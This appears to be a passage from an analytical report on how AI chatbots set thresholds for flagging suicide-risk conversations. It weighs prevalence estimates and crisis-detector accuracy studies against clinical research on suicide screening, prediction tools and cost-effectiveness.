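To set a working threshold, a developer needs to know how common emergencies are among its users and how often its detector is wrong. OpenAI has estimated how often suicidal thoughts come up in ChatGPT, and several research groups have measured how well software recognises them in text. Together, these figures suggest that most automatic flags on a general-purpose chatbot would be false. The proportion could be five in six or ninety-nine in a hundred, depending on how often the detector flags sad, angry or morbid messages from people who are not in danger, which few tests measure well.

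### How often suicidal thoughts come up

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. HTWorld's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a figure of 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

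The 0.15% of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% of messages also covers hints and thoughts without intent. The message about never waking up would probably count towards the second figure but not the first. The share of users who express any suicidal thoughts in a week is therefore likely to be higher than 0.15%, but OpenAI did not publish it.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, had outside mental health experts review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occur in real traffic. It gave no sample size, error range or accuracy figures for the detector. It called the results an initial analysis that may change significantly, and warned that small differences in measurement can have a large effect when events are this rare.

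Suppose the true share is 0.15%, and the company uses a detector with 99% sensitivity and 99.2% specificity. The detector flags 0.95% of users, about six times the true share, so the company has to subtract the false alarms it expects. If it believes the specificity is 99.1%, its corrected estimate is 0.05%, or about 390,000 people. If it believes the specificity is 99.3%, the estimate is 0.25%, or 2 million people. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the relevant conversations.

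The October 2025 data still seem to be the most recent. In September 2026, NPR used them to estimate that more than a million users a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, which would mean at least 1.35 million people if the share had stayed the same. But the users, the model and the detector may all have changed since October 2025.

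Estimates for mental health conversations in general vary even more. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection of transcripts. They found that 0.21% met a narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem. Their broad definition included any conversation that touched on mental health, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many.

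The 4.90% figure is less certain than its confidence interval of 4.84–4.95% suggests, because the interval covers only sampling error. When human reviewers coded 370 of the conversations, they found that the classifier had a specificity of 95%. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated conversations would report a share of about 5% even if nobody had mentioned mental health. However, the accuracy figures imply that roughly a tenth of the 370 conversations did concern mental health, which is about twice 4.90%.

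Neither definition gives a count of emergencies. McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report crisis conversations separately from clinical help-seeking and general emotional talk. Developers need the crisis count to set a threshold.

The base rate also differs between groups of users. In a study reported in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026), almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 brief from the US Government Accountability Office. Seeking advice is not an emergency, but a flag on an account with a history of severe distress is more likely to indicate a real emergency than the same flag on an average account.

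### A filter built to recognise crises

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of a crisis detector, a filter built by the health technology company Verily Life Sciences. Verily funded the study, and eight of the nine authors work for the company and own equity in it.

The filter is a language model instructed to decide whether a message shows a crisis and, if so, what kind. The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages, half of them crisis messages. The 900 crisis messages included 100 each on abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse and violence towards others, plus 100 that mixed several of these. Two clinicians, both Verily employees, labelled all 1,800. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the other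 900, which gives a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992.

These messages were easy to tell apart. In 91% of the crisis messages, the writer stated the risk outright. The non-crisis messages covered topics such as appointments, insurance, laboratory results and diet, but not grief, a bad breakup or a scene in a novel. The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on the labels, with a kappa of 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). McBain's reviewers, who read real conversations, reached a kappa of only 0.65 when they judged whether a conversation was about mental health.

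Nelson and colleagues also tried the filter on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a safety dataset published by NVIDIA. Half of the messages were not crises. Two clinicians checked the labels and changed 55 of them. The filter still caught 98.2% of the crisis messages, but it wrongly flagged 56 of the 397 others, a false-alarm rate of 14.1%, up from 0.8%.

The researchers ran two general moderation tools, one from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, on the same messages. They also projected each tool's PPV if 2% of messages involved a crisis.

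| Detector | Test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Projected PPV at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | Verily | 0.990 | 0.992 | 71.6% |
| OpenAI moderation | Verily | 0.419 | 0.999 | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | Verily | 0.759 | 0.756 | 6.0% |
| Verily filter | NVIDIA | 0.982 | 0.859 | 12.4% |
| OpenAI moderation | NVIDIA | 0.882 | 0.899 | 15.1% |
| NVIDIA guardrail | NVIDIA | 0.907 | 0.886 | 14.0% |

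OpenAI's tool has the highest PPV on Verily's messages but misses more than half of the crises. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tool was not built to detect several of Verily's categories. It caught 68% of the messages about suicide and 70% of those about self-harm, but only 10% of those about neglect. Its specificity of 0.999 is based on a single false alarm in 900 messages, so the projected PPV could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 99%.

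The three tools perform similarly on NVIDIA's messages, and their specificities do not differ significantly. NVIDIA had used some of these messages to train its own guardrail, which may inflate the guardrail's score. Verily's filter finds more crises than either competitor, but it has no clear advantage in avoiding false alarms when the non-crisis messages also touch on suicide. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best detectors would raise too many false alarms to work without human oversight.

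### False alarms among 800 million users

A 2% base rate is more than ten times OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. The table below applies the test results to 800 million weekly users, 1.2 million of whom have conversations the detector should flag. Each user counts as one case.

| Test results used | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter, Verily messages | 1.19 million | 12,000 | 6.4 million | 16% |
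| Verily filter, NVIDIA messages | 1.18 million | 22,000 | 113 million | 1% |
| OpenAI moderation, Verily messages | 503,000 | 697,000 | 0.8 million | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation, NVIDIA messages | 1.06 million | 142,000 | 81 million | 1% |

Under the invented thresholds in the previous section, a flag that is right 16% of the time would justify human review (threshold 10%) but not alerting a relative (threshold 40%). A flag that is right 1% of the time would barely justify giving a helpline number.

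Human review helps much more when a larger share of the flags are real. Suppose again that reviewers correctly identify 90% of the people in danger and 95% of those who are not. If 16% of the flags are real, about 77% of the cases that reviewers confirm will be real. If only 1% of the flags are real, only about 16% of confirmed cases will be, which is too low for an alert.

Reviewers would also have to read all these conversations. At two minutes each, 7.6 million flags a week would require more than 6,000 full-time reviewers, and 114 million would require about 95,000. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

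For 40% of flags to be real at this base rate, a detector with 99% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.8%, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%. A test with 900 non-crisis messages is too small to establish that, because even if the detector raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The test would need about 1,500 non-crisis messages without a single false alarm, and the messages would have to resemble what people actually type.

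Most of what people type into ChatGPT has nothing to do with mental health, so the specificity of 0.859 is probably too low for a general chatbot. Suppose 5% of users talk about mental health, the filter wrongly flags 14.1% of those who are not in danger, and it never flags anyone else by mistake. Its overall specificity would be 99.3%, close to the result on Verily's own messages, and its PPV would be about 18%. But every false alarm would go to someone who had been talking about their mental health. These users are the most likely to have something to disclose later, so it matters most that a company not discourage them.

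### Why these sums are only illustrative

The calculation combines a base rate for users with error rates for single messages. If we use OpenAI's base rate for messages, 0.05%, the PPV of Verily's filter falls to about 6% with the error rates measured on Verily's messages, and to 0.3% with those measured on NVIDIA's.

Users also send more than one message, and each one is another chance for a mistake. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 messages at a specificity of 0.992 would be

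1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 33%.

A third of users not in danger would get at least one false alarm. Keeping that share below 1% would require a specificity of about 99.98% for each message.

Errors are not independent in practice. A crime writer may set off the filter every evening, while someone who only asks for spreadsheet formulas never does. False alarms would therefore reach fewer than a third of users but would affect some of them repeatedly. People in crisis are more likely to be detected if they send several messages about it. If errors were independent, a detector that catches only 41.9% of crisis messages would catch 93% of people who send five, but still only 41.9% of people who send one.

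OpenAI's figure counts people who express planning or intent, who may not be in present danger. If only a tenth of them were in present danger, and the filter could not distinguish them from the rest, the PPV for present danger would fall from 16% to 1.6%. The "missed" column also leaves out everyone in danger who never writes anything a detector could recognise. But Verily's filter looks for psychosis, abuse and other crises too, so some of the alarms the table counts as false would be real emergencies of another kind.

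None of the test messages came from real users, and companies can use other detectors or cut-offs. The calculations show how sensitive PPV is to small changes in specificity, but they don't measure how many false alarms ChatGPT raises.

### Signals that are easy to miss

People in distress often hint at it instead of saying it directly. A caregiver who writes "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this" may mean caregiving or living. The Verily dataset contains about 80 crisis messages that its designers considered ambiguous. Even if all nine messages the filter missed were ambiguous, it still caught 89% of the ambiguous ones. That is encouraging, but the result applies to single messages and to a filter that only looks for crises.

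An assistant in the middle of a long conversation may do much worse. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four models in 17 scripted conversations with family caregivers, from three turns to more than twenty. Another language model judged whether their replies recognised signs of crisis. On average, the models recognised 36.9% of explicit signals and 13.8% of masked ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best (58.3% and 31.2%), and GPT-4o Mini did worst (18.2% and 5.3%).

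The figure for explicit signals is hard to reconcile with the near-universal referrals that Nepal and colleagues found. Their conversations opened with the distress, whereas Madad's scripts placed it among questions about medication, money and a parent's care. The models and the scoring also differed. Madad ran each conversation once per model and had not yet compared the judge's scores with human experts' scores. The judge was an Anthropic model, which may have raised Claude's scores, and all four models tested are now out of date. Madad also works for GiveCare, a company that makes a caregiving app.

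The gap between explicit and masked signals is more credible than either figure, because it appeared in all four models under the same judge. It also weakens the case for Madad's proposed remedy of adding fixed rules, such as keyword detection, that route crises separately. A keyword rule would catch many of the explicit statements that the assistants missed, but it would help little with masked ones, which by definition avoid the obvious words.

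Some masked signals are ambiguous to any reader. If 10 of every 100 people who write the caregiver's sentence are in danger, a detector that flags all 100 is wrong about 90 of them, however well it processes language. To do better, it needs more information about each person.

### Language models compared with a psychologist

Companies increasingly use language models to read conversations and decide which ones a human should see. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three language models' ratings with a psychologist's. The models rated 3,000 chatbot replies from scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, and the psychologist rated a sample of them. All three models and the psychologist gave complete ratings for 173 replies, including whether a crisis was present.

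| Judge | Share of turns flagged | Psychologist's flags missed | Flags the psychologist did not raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologist | 6.9% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.1% | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.8% | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 2 | 15 |

All three models flagged more turns than the psychologist, and Claude flagged about twice as many. In one conversation, the user swore about being angry and the chatbot added an unprompted line about calling emergency services. Claude flagged the exchange for possible violence.

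Keeman and Keeman consider false alarms the right kind of error for a screening tool, which they compare to a smoke alarm. A false alarm means a reviewer has to take a second look, but someone may die if the tool misses a crisis. That argument supports sending more conversations to reviewers, but not sending more alerts to relatives.

The models flagged more turns than the psychologist but still missed some of the 12 that the psychologist flagged. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini each missed three, and Claude missed two. With only 12 cases, one more miss would change a model's miss rate by about eight percentage points. The comparison also relies on a single psychologist, who helped design the test, and a stricter or more lenient one would have changed the models' results.

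*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that chatbots may overestimate or underestimate severe cases compared with professionals. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, finds that general-purpose chatbots are systematically miscalibrated at intermediate levels of risk. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will always err on the side of caution.

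### How earlier messages change the probability

Most of these tests give the detector a single message. Nelson and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and note that safety filters are known to fail more often in longer conversations. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the single messages that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues labelled for their own test of crisis classification. But *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that danger in chatbot use tends to develop over days or weeks and rarely appears at "a single tipping point".

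Probability theory gives a simple way to combine messages. The detector starts with the odds that a user is in danger, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more often people in danger write something like this than other people do:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 0.15% of users are in danger, and people in danger are 30 times as likely as others to write "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this." After that message, the probability that the user is in danger is 4.3%. If the user then writes that nobody would miss them, which people in danger are 10 times as likely as others to write, the probability rises to 31%. If the user instead writes that the night shifts end on Friday and they can't wait to sleep, which people in danger are a tenth as likely as others to write, it falls to 0.4%. The ratios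 are invented, but they show how the same sentence could justify anything from continued listening to human review, depending on what the user writes next.

A flag from a detector works the same way. Its likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For Verily's filter, the ratio is about 124 on Verily's messages and 7 on NVIDIA's. A ratio of 7 raises the probability for an average user from 0.15% to 1%. The same flag raises it to 24% for a user whose earlier messages have already brought it to 4.3%, but a detector that assesses each message separately doesn't use that earlier evidence.

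Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one accounts for what the user has already said. Someone in a low mood may express the same hopelessness in six different ways, with each repetition adding very little evidence of an emergency. A system that treats all six as independent evidence will soon estimate that an emergency is almost certain. Developers need data from whole conversations to tell how much to discount the repetition. Conversations that clinicians have labelled turn by turn would supply that data, but they are harder to collect than single messages and much more private.

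An assistant can also gather more evidence by asking the user directly about suicidal thoughts. If the question has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, as in the earlier example, a yes multiplies the odds by 8 and a no divides them by 4.5. For the user with a 4.3% probability, a yes would raise it to about 27% and a no would lower it to 1%.

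## Clinical studies of suicide screening and prediction

Hospitals faced the problem of setting a threshold long before chatbots. Patients who come to an emergency department after self-harm have a much higher risk of suicide than most people, but very few die by suicide in the following months. Over the past 50 years, researchers have built questionnaires, checklists and, more recently, algorithms to identify the patients at highest risk. Most of these tools predict poorly. They may still be worth using if the hospital can offer flagged patients something helpful and harmless. One economic analysis supports acting even when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted outcome, is below 1%.

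### Risk scales after self-harm

Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, applied four risk scales to the records of 4,000 visits to English emergency departments after self-harm and followed the patients for six months. After 28% of the visits, the patient returned having self-harmed again. The patient died by suicide after 18 (0.45%) of the 3,962 visits for which the researchers had mortality data.

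The Manchester Self-Harm Rule and the ReACT rule each have four yes-or-no items, and a single yes puts the patient in the higher-risk group. The SAD PERSONS scale and its modified version each add up scores on ten items. In the table, a rating of moderate or high risk counts as a flag.

| Scale | Share of visits flagged | Share of the 18 suicides flagged | PPV for suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester rule | 89% | 89% | 0.5% |
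| ReACT | 82% | 78% | 0.4% |
| SAD PERSONS | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Modified SAD PERSONS | 10% | 17% | 0.7% |

The Manchester rule has a sensitivity of 89%, but it also flags 89% of all patients. Flagging the same number of patients at random would be expected to find about the same share of the suicides. The probability of suicide was 0.456% after a flag from the Manchester rule, compared with 0.454% before it. The rule's specificity is 11%, and ReACT's is 18%.

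With only 18 deaths, these estimates are rough, and the researchers had to reconstruct some items from incomplete records. The Manchester rule did better at predicting repeat self-harm, which was more common. Patients self-harmed again after 31% of the visits it flagged and 5% of those it didn't.

Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues (2017) found in *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* that none of the 15 instruments they assessed met their minimum standard of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. They chose 80% because they considered it unacceptable to miss more than one in five people when the outcome is so serious, though they admit the figure is arbitrary. The Beck Hopelessness Scale came close for suicide, with 89% sensitivity and 42% specificity. SAD PERSONS identified only 15% of people who later attempted suicide.

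Even an instrument that just met the standard would give a hospital little information. If 0.5% of patients will die by suicide, the rate among those it flagged would be 0.8%.

### Machine-learning predictors

Newer tools search medical records for patterns instead of adding up answers to a few questions. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms identified 45–46% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, with a specificity of 93–95%. The PPV was 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm.

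Some individual studies report much better results, often because of their design. If a researcher compares 500 people who self-harmed with 500 who did not, the base rate in the sample is 50%, and the PPV is a poor guide to the PPV in a hospital where the base rate is 2%. Spittal and colleagues therefore calculated PPVs using the base rates of real populations. Their pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, and the table uses 10.

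| Outcome within a year | Base rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They would classify most of the people who go on to die as low risk, and most of the places in an expensive programme would go to people who did not need them.

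However, the low sensitivity is partly due to the choice of cut-off. When a study reported several cut-offs, the reviewers used the one that flagged the top 5% of patients. A looser cut-off would have missed fewer people.

The reviewers also judge the algorithms to be no better than the old scales, although a likelihood ratio near 10 is far more informative than the Manchester rule's 1.003. That comparison favors most of the algorithms because they had an easier task. Only six of the 53 studies were confined to people with a history of self-harm, and it is harder to tell one self-harm patient from another than to tell a patient with a history of suicide attempts from an ordinary hospital patient. Only three studies had a low risk of bias.

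In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) revisit a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false alarms and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They propose that mental health services stop sorting patients by risk and try to give all of them an adequate standard of care.

### What guidelines recommend

The guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) similarly advises against using risk scales to decide who gets care after self-harm. It recommends instead that a mental health professional talk with each patient about why they self-harmed and what care they need, and make sure they are offered it. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports similar advice in Australia and New Zealand. It also points to an ambiguity in the English guideline, which still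 calls for clinicians to write a "risk formulation" that draws on much the same factors as the scales.

American health organizations disagree about screening for suicide risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which reviews the evidence on preventive care, recommends screening adults for depression. But *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals* notes that in 2022 the Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening the population for suicide risk. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires them to use evidence-based tools to screen patients at risk.

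A hospital could follow both NICE and the Joint Commission by asking patients about suicidal thoughts to start a conversation, and not using the resulting score to ration care.

### When a PPV of 1% is enough

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think the critics have given up too soon. They argue, in line with the threshold formula, that a low PPV may be acceptable if being flagged does no harm and the intervention has other benefits. They concede that frequent false alarms can wear clinicians out, and that they know of no trial of whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes. (Fazel helped to develop two such models.)

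In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) estimated how accurate a prediction model must be to justify its cost. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor, about 0.175% of whom attempt suicide in a year. The model flags some patients, a doctor assesses each of them at a cost of $76, and the patients then receive one of two interventions. The cheaper one is a safety plan, a written list of steps for getting through a crisis, with a few follow-up phone calls. The other is a course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The researchers counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 per year of life in full health gained.

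At a specificity of 95%, the calls became cost-effective once 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year, and CBT became cost-effective at 1.7%. The table applies these thresholds to 1,000 flagged patients.

| | Safety plan and calls | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts expected without the intervention | 8 | 17 |
| Assumed reduction in attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Assumed share of patients who accept | 99% | 90% |
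| Attempts prevented | 1.4 | 8 |
| Health care cost per treated patient | $96 | $1,088 |

Calling flagged patients would be worth the money even if more than 99% of the flags were false alarms. Cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) costs about eleven times as much as the calls but prevents roughly three times as large a share of attempts, so the risk threshold at which it is worth paying for is only about twice as high. Doctors already accept similar odds in stroke prevention. US guidelines recommend offering anticoagulants to patients with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke passes 0.6–2%.

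The thresholds depend heavily on how well the intervention works. When Ross and colleagues halved the assumed effects, both thresholds doubled. The evidence is compatible with the calls reducing attempts by 3% to 29%. If the reduction were 3%, the threshold for the calls would be about 4.5% instead of 0.8%.

Most of the trials behind these effects enrolled people who had come to an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. Patients whom an algorithm identifies from their records may not want help and may benefit less. The model also omits harms from being flagged, such as stigma, because nobody had measured them in primary care. Ross and colleagues think their results justify pilot projects but not large-scale use.

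The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they are considering different patients. The 0.175% risk among primary care patients is well below both thresholds, so a health system that wants to offer calls needs some way to find a group at higher risk. People who have just self-harmed are already at high risk. Even those whom the Manchester rule rated low-risk self-harmed again after 5% of visits. Repeat self-harm is a broader outcome than a suicide attempt, but 5% is about three times the threshold for CBT. On these figures, the hospital should offer help to all of them, as NICE recommends, and a scale would not improve that decision.

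### The 1% cut-off in OxMIS

OxMIS estimates the risk of suicide within 12 months in people with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders. *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness* (Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues, 2022) modelled the tool's use in England with a cut-off of 1%. Patients above the cut-off received four extra clinical reviews and a further assessment, which the researchers assumed would lower their risk of suicide by a tenth. In the main analysis, the tool saved £599 per patient.

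The saving comes from treating fewer patients, which accounts for about £404, and from a cheaper assessment, which accounts for the rest. The researchers assumed that clinicians without the tool would give half of all patients the extra care, whereas OxMIS would select only a quarter. Preventing suicide contributes little to the saving, because under the model's assumptions the extra care prevents about four deaths per 10,000 patients with or without OxMIS. The small gain in quality of life comes mostly from fewer patients having side effects from treatment.

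If clinicians without the tool actually gave extra care to a quarter of patients, most of the saving would disappear. The analysis also did not compare the 1% cut-off with others, so it is weak evidence that 1% is the right threshold, even for these patients. It does illustrate how a decent tool can spare people treatment they don't need, a benefit that the debate about missed cases tends to obscure.

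### Whether asking about suicide does harm

Many people fear that asking someone directly about suicide could put the idea into their head. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that 65% of research ethics committee members in a 2015 survey worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk.

*On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found no significant harm from asking people about suicidal thoughts. Other studies have found that talking about suicide often reduces distress. In one small study of people with bipolar disorder, 17 of 20 participants did not find the discussion distressing.

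Asking also brings out information that people don't volunteer. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used language models to judge from written answers how much support people needed. The judgements became more accurate when the researchers added an explicit question about suicidality, although part of the improvement came from how they defined need. In an earlier study of 483 patients that Steeg and colleagues describe, patients' own ratings of their risk predicted repeat self-harm better than the scales did.

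These findings support the earlier example's assumption that being asked about suicide does little harm. But the studies tested for increases in distress and suicidal thoughts, not for reluctance to talk the next time. Their participants had also agreed to take part in research or were seeing a clinician, so they may have minded the question less than chatbot users would, especially if an assistant asked it every evening.

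### How accurate the brief screens are

American hospitals commonly use two short sets of questions, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) tool and the brief version of the C-SSRS. *The Impact of Family Factors on Adolescent Intensive Outpatient Psychotherapy Outcomes* describes the ASQ's four questions, which range from whether the patient has wished to be dead to whether they have tried to kill themselves.

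Aseltine, Sacco and colleagues (2025), in *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk*, studied the two together in 19,653 patients aged 10 to 18 at a children's emergency department. Staff asked the ASQ questions first. They followed with the C-SSRS if the answers suggested some risk but no immediate danger. Over the next six months to two and a half years, 495 of the patients (2.5%) received treatment for a suicide attempt.

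| | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ and brief C-SSRS | 37% | 93% | 11% |
| Algorithm using medical records | 51% | 93% | 16% |

The researchers set the algorithm's cut-off so that it flagged as many patients as the screen did. Of the 495, both methods flagged 126, the algorithm alone flagged 125, the screen alone flagged 55, and both missed 189.

The 37% is not the share of suicidal young people who admit to suicidal thoughts. Among the patients whom both methods flagged, the median time to an attempt was about four months, so a patient could truthfully answer "no" and become suicidal later. Other patients probably hid their thoughts. Staff had not screened 12% of the patients, and the study counted them as low-risk. The hospital also offered further help to patients who screened positive, which may have prevented some attempts and caused correct positive results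 to be counted as false.

The full C-SSRS is no better at predicting later suicide attempts. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* (Kimbrel, Beckham and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies in which the area under its ROC curve was at most 0.67. This area is the probability that a person who later attempted suicide had a higher score than a person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Clinicians relying on their own judgement do no better. In a meta-analysis the paper also cites, they identified only 31% of the people who went on to self-harm.

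The Durham Risk Score did much better, with an area under the curve of 0.92 in the validation sample. It combines up to 23 facts about a person's history and circumstances. The 15% of participants with the highest scores accounted for 82% of later attempts, but only about 4% of that group attempted suicide during the one to three years of follow-up. The developers tested the score on existing survey data and say it still needs independent testing on new patients.

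### Screening with and without follow-up

Identifying people at risk helps them only if useful care follows. In *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017) report the ED-SAFE study, which tested screening and intervention separately in eight American emergency departments. The departments first gave their usual care, then introduced screening for every patient, and finally added an intervention for those at risk. Across the three phases, the researchers enrolled 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the past week, and followed them for a year.

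| Phase | Participants | Attempted suicide within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 23% |
| Screening alone | 377 | 22% |
| Screening and intervention | 502 | 18% |

Screening found more people at risk. *Improving Suicide Risk Screening and Detection in the Emergency Department* reports that over the study's three phases, the share of visits with a documented screen rose from 26% to 84%, and the share in which staff detected a risk rose from 2.9% to 5.7%. But participants in the screening phase did little better than those who had received usual care.

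The intervention had three parts: a second assessment by the emergency doctor, a safety plan, and up to seven phone calls over the following year, mostly from psychologists. The calls probably produced most of the benefit. Staff documented the standard version of the second assessment for only 4% of patients, and only 37% of those who took the first call remembered getting a written safety plan. But 61% of patients completed at least one call, and half of those completed six or more. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* estimates that the intervention kept one person from attempting suicide for every 22 who received it.

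The researchers did not assign patients to the phases at random, so other changes between 2010 and 2013 may have affected the results. The fall in total attempts was only just statistically significant. All three groups also received research calls in which interviewers asked about suicidality and connected anyone at risk to a hotline, so "usual care" included more contact than most patients get. Because everyone enrolled was already known to be at risk, the comparison cannot show how much screening helps people staff would otherwise have missed.

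*Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* describes the programme as resource-intensive and difficult for hospitals to sustain without research support. Results for young people are less encouraging. *Interventions for self-harm and suicidality in paediatric emergency departments*, a 2025 overview of reviews, found that emergency department interventions did little to reduce later attempts but got more patients into outpatient care. One of those reviews found that every effective programme included follow-up contact.

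### What carries over to an assistant

The argument for asking about suicide is the one that best applies to AI assistants, because they can ask a direct question with little effort. The advice against using risk scores to decide who gets help also applies. An assistant that withheld a helpline number because a user's messages looked low-risk would repeat the mistake that NICE warns hospitals about.

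The numbers in these studies don't apply directly to an AI assistant's users, who are a different population. *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population* (2024), a page from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that 3–8% of emergency patients disclose suicidal thoughts when screened. OpenAI reports explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of its weekly users. The benefit of a response also shrinks as the risk falls. In ED-SAFE, 23% of patients attempted suicide under usual care, and the intervention cut that share by about a fifth. If it achieved the same proportional reduction among people of whom 1% would attempt suicide, staff would have to call about 500 people to prevent one from making an attempt, instead of 22.

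Hubers, Moaddine and colleagues, in *Suicidal ideation and subsequent completed suicide in both psychiatric and non-psychiatric populations*, combined 73 studies and found that people who had expressed suicidal thoughts had a clearly higher risk of suicide. An assistant that asks its question only after a user discloses such thoughts is therefore somewhat closer to the clinic's position.

The outcome differs as well. Clinical tools predict attempts and deaths over months or years, while an assistant has to judge whether someone is in danger now. Shorter windows make prediction look worse. Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, flagged the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk after they left hospital. The PPV for suicide was 1.6% over 180 days but only 0.19% over seven. (The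 sensitivities they report at looser cut-offs are too high for a model with an area under the curve of 0.64, but the drop in PPV follows mainly from how few people die within any one week.)

An assistant may be able to judge present danger more accurately than clinical tools predict later outcomes. A user who writes that they have a plan for tonight has given direct evidence about tonight, which a list of old diagnoses cannot provide. Clinical studies have not tested this kind of judgement, because they check their tools against what happened later.

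An assistant falls furthest short in the follow-up. Ross and colleagues' thresholds assume that a doctor assesses every flagged patient and that nearly all of them accept the calls that follow. When an assistant gives a helpline number, the user has to take the next step. Suppose a referral would be worth making above a probability of 1% if everyone followed it. If only a tenth of users in danger do, the benefit falls to a tenth, but the referral bothers users who did not need it just as much, so the threshold rises to about 9%. A developer could lower the threshold by making the referral easier to act on, for example by offering to connect the user straight away.

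The consequences of a false alarm also differ. In the economic models, it mainly uses up money and staff time, whereas an unneeded banner mostly harms the user. Deterring disclosure also matters more for an assistant, because its classifier depends on what the user chooses to write. Hospital patients conceal suicidal thoughts too, often because they fear what will follow, but an algorithm that works from medical records can still flag them.

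## Audits of how chatbots answer disclosures

Researchers have to infer a chatbot's escalation threshold from its answers to simulated disclosures, whereas a hospital that uses a screening questionnaire can look up the score that marks a patient as high-risk. Audits from 2026 found that current chatbots recommend outside help when a user first mentions wanting to be dead, but differ greatly in what they do if the user refuses it. Few audits include people who are in no danger, so much less is known about how chatbots treat them.

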